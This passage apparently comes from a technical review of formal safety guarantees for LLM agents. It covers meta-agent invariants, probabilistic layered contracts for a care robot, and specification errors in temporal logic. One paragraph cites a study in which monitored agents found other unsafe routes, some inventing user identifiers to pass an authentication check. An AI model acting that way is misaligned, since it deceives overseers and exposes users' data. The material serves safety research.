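
The proof also assumes that agents have no other way to act. In Sterling's definitions, a tool only supplies answers. A real agent with access to a payment tool could pay an invoice while preparing its proposal, and the meta-agent's records would still show no spending. Developers therefore have to make every tool that changes the outside world accessible only through the meta-agent. Like AJPF's results about beliefs, the theorem describes the system's records and doesn't guarantee that they match reality, so someone has to ensure that separately.

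A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions. The induction is simple enough to check by hand. According to the main text, the log stores each new state with a proof that the invariants hold, but the formal definition in the appendix stores only the action, the time, the verdict and, for refusals, the invariant that failed. An auditor could still reconstruct every state by replaying the approved actions from the start.

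Some evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions isn't enough to make an agent useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and highlights one in which agents handled customers' transactions. Monitors blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Some invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. If a system records such an identifier as genuine, its records will satisfy an invariant like "only authenticated users see their data" even though the invariant is false in reality.

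The 5% figure comes from a single study and may depend on how the monitors responded to a violation. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, restricts what the model can write as it composes a tool call, so that the call obeys the rules. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Helping an agent find a permitted action therefore looks more promising than only refusing forbidden ones.

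### Contracts with probabilities

A meta-agent can enforce only what the system knows when the proposal arrives. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build their case for layered checks on this limitation. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver asks to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Its safety depends on three kinds of information:

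| Layer | What it checks | When the information exists | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan match the instruction and the rules? | Before the robot observes anything | Reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Is the robot certified to act in these surroundings? | After sensing, before moving | Block the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
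| Functional | Is the movement itself safe? | During the movement | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

Bensalem and colleagues argue from three premises that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers. First, a plan needs authorisation before it starts, because physical actions are often irreversible. Second, nobody can certify the surroundings before observing them. Third, nobody can certify a movement before it takes place, except by simulation or by worst-case limits too strict to be practical. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract that holds with some probability, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

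If *U*, *O* and *F* are the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, then

P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*)

The illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 give P(safe) = 0.857. If one knows only each layer's overall success rate, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, then P(safe) is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77, however the failures overlap. No layer can make up for another, because each guards against a different danger. If poor sensors reduce the operational layer's success rate to 0.75, the robot can't be safe more than 75% of the time, even with perfect checks elsewhere.

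The example is useful only as an illustration. Another exact formula in the paper gives 0.826 for the same robot, because the assumed rates of joint failure contradict the assumed conditional probabilities. Another formula is printed as a lower bound but is actually an upper bound. Even at 0.857, a robot that carried out ten such plans a day, with independent outcomes, would avoid violations on only about one day in five.

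The claim that information arrives in stages is convincing. The argument that three layers are the minimum is less convincing, because Bensalem and colleagues count a two-part design that makes all three checks in the right order as a three-layer design with a hidden boundary. This makes their conclusion nearly true by definition. The division also suits robots better than agents with no movement to control, such as one that only files insurance claims.

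The weakest premise is that somebody can estimate each layer's probability. Even with independent trials, one needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A language agent's steps aren't independent, because each depends on the text so far. The estimates also stop being valid when the developer changes the model or when the surroundings no longer match those in the trials. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe their formulas as a goal for certification that isn't ready for use. Sterling's theorem contains no probabilities, so it still holds when the model changes but can't express how often the robot misunderstands an instruction.

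### Formulas that don't mean what the instruction meant

The invariants and contracts usually come from instructions in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each with the state before it. They define a safety property as any temporal-logic formula about these actions and states, including formulas that this reference would call liveness properties. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in their survey, used in 13 of the 38 studies.

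Because a plan is finite, the operators behave slightly differently than they do on endless runs. A complete plan in which the robot never delivers the parcel violates "eventually delivered", since there is no later step in which to deliver it. At the last step, "next *p*" is false whatever *p* is, because there is no next step.

Suppose a company tells its agent to get approval before every payment over $50,000, and a language model translates this as

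(no large payment) U approval

The formula doesn't express the intended rule, although it is well formed and sounds right. A plan in which the agent gets approval once and then makes two large payments satisfies it, because "until" places no constraint on what happens after the first approval. It also rules out a plan with no approvals and no large payments, because the strong "until" used here requires an approval to occur eventually. Fixing the formula requires the weak "until" and a clause that restarts the rule after each payment. If that clause uses "next", the formula will wrongly rule out every plan that ends with a large payment.

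The survey's clearest figures on such errors are for PDDL, a language that describes planning problems by their objects, start state and goal. On the Planetarium benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's PDDL translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study achieves an error rate in meaning below 10% across open-ended tasks.

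GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the PDDL figures probably understate what current models can do. The difficulty remains as long as some translations are wrong, because wrong translations look just like correct ones. The benchmark detects errors by comparing each translation with a correct reference, which a developer with a new requirement doesn't have.

Some tools ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, and others break long requirements into simpler parts. Both reduce errors but don't guarantee that none remain. A developer can also use a model checker to generate one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, and show both to the person who gave the instruction. In the payment example, the run with one approval and two payments would reveal the mistake at once.

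Sterling's method has the same problem. A human expert first writes a structured description of the field, with its entities, processes and rules, and a language model then derives the agents' roles and the list of invariants. The theorem holds whatever is on the list, so it cannot reveal a missing rule. Sterling therefore suggests following a patient through every stage of the process and checking that some invariant blocks each forbidden change. This would catch a missing rule if the expert thinks of the case it should cover.

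### Are modular agents easier to make safe?

In all these proposals, the language model remains a component that nobody can properly inspect. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose replacing such systems with large-scale cognitive architectures. They argue that an architecture with distinct modules and clear interfaces is safer because researchers can inspect and verify each module independently.

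The shared budget shows why separate verification may not be enough. Suppose one team proves that A never spends more than $45,000 and another proves that B never spends more than $60,000. Both proofs are correct and the interfaces are clear, yet the system can still spend $105,000. Separate checks help only if the modules' properties together imply the property wanted of the whole. Lowering B's limit to $55,000 would meet this condition and remove the need for a meta-agent, but B could then never spend $60,000, even when A spends nothing.

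The modules must also have the properties that the argument relies on. The air-taxi copilot lacked a property that its team's proof assumed.

Mineault and colleagues have a harder problem, because they want modules with human-like assumptions about the physical and social world, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. They acknowledge that writing these assumptions formally has proved very difficult beyond small prototypes. Their solution is to collect data on how people behave in many tasks, which reflects the assumptions implicitly, and train networks on it. But this makes the modules much less attractive for verification, because a network trained to behave as people do may have a clear interface but no explicit statement that anyone could prove.

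In part of the proposal, one network would translate each task into a short program that represents how an intelligent agent might think about it, and researchers could inspect that program before anything runs. This is the same strategy as treating a language model as an arbitrary proposer and checking its proposals. However, calculating exactly what such a program implies usually takes too long, so another network would estimate the result. The agent's behaviour may therefore violate a safety property that follows from the program, unless someone can also bound the estimate's error.
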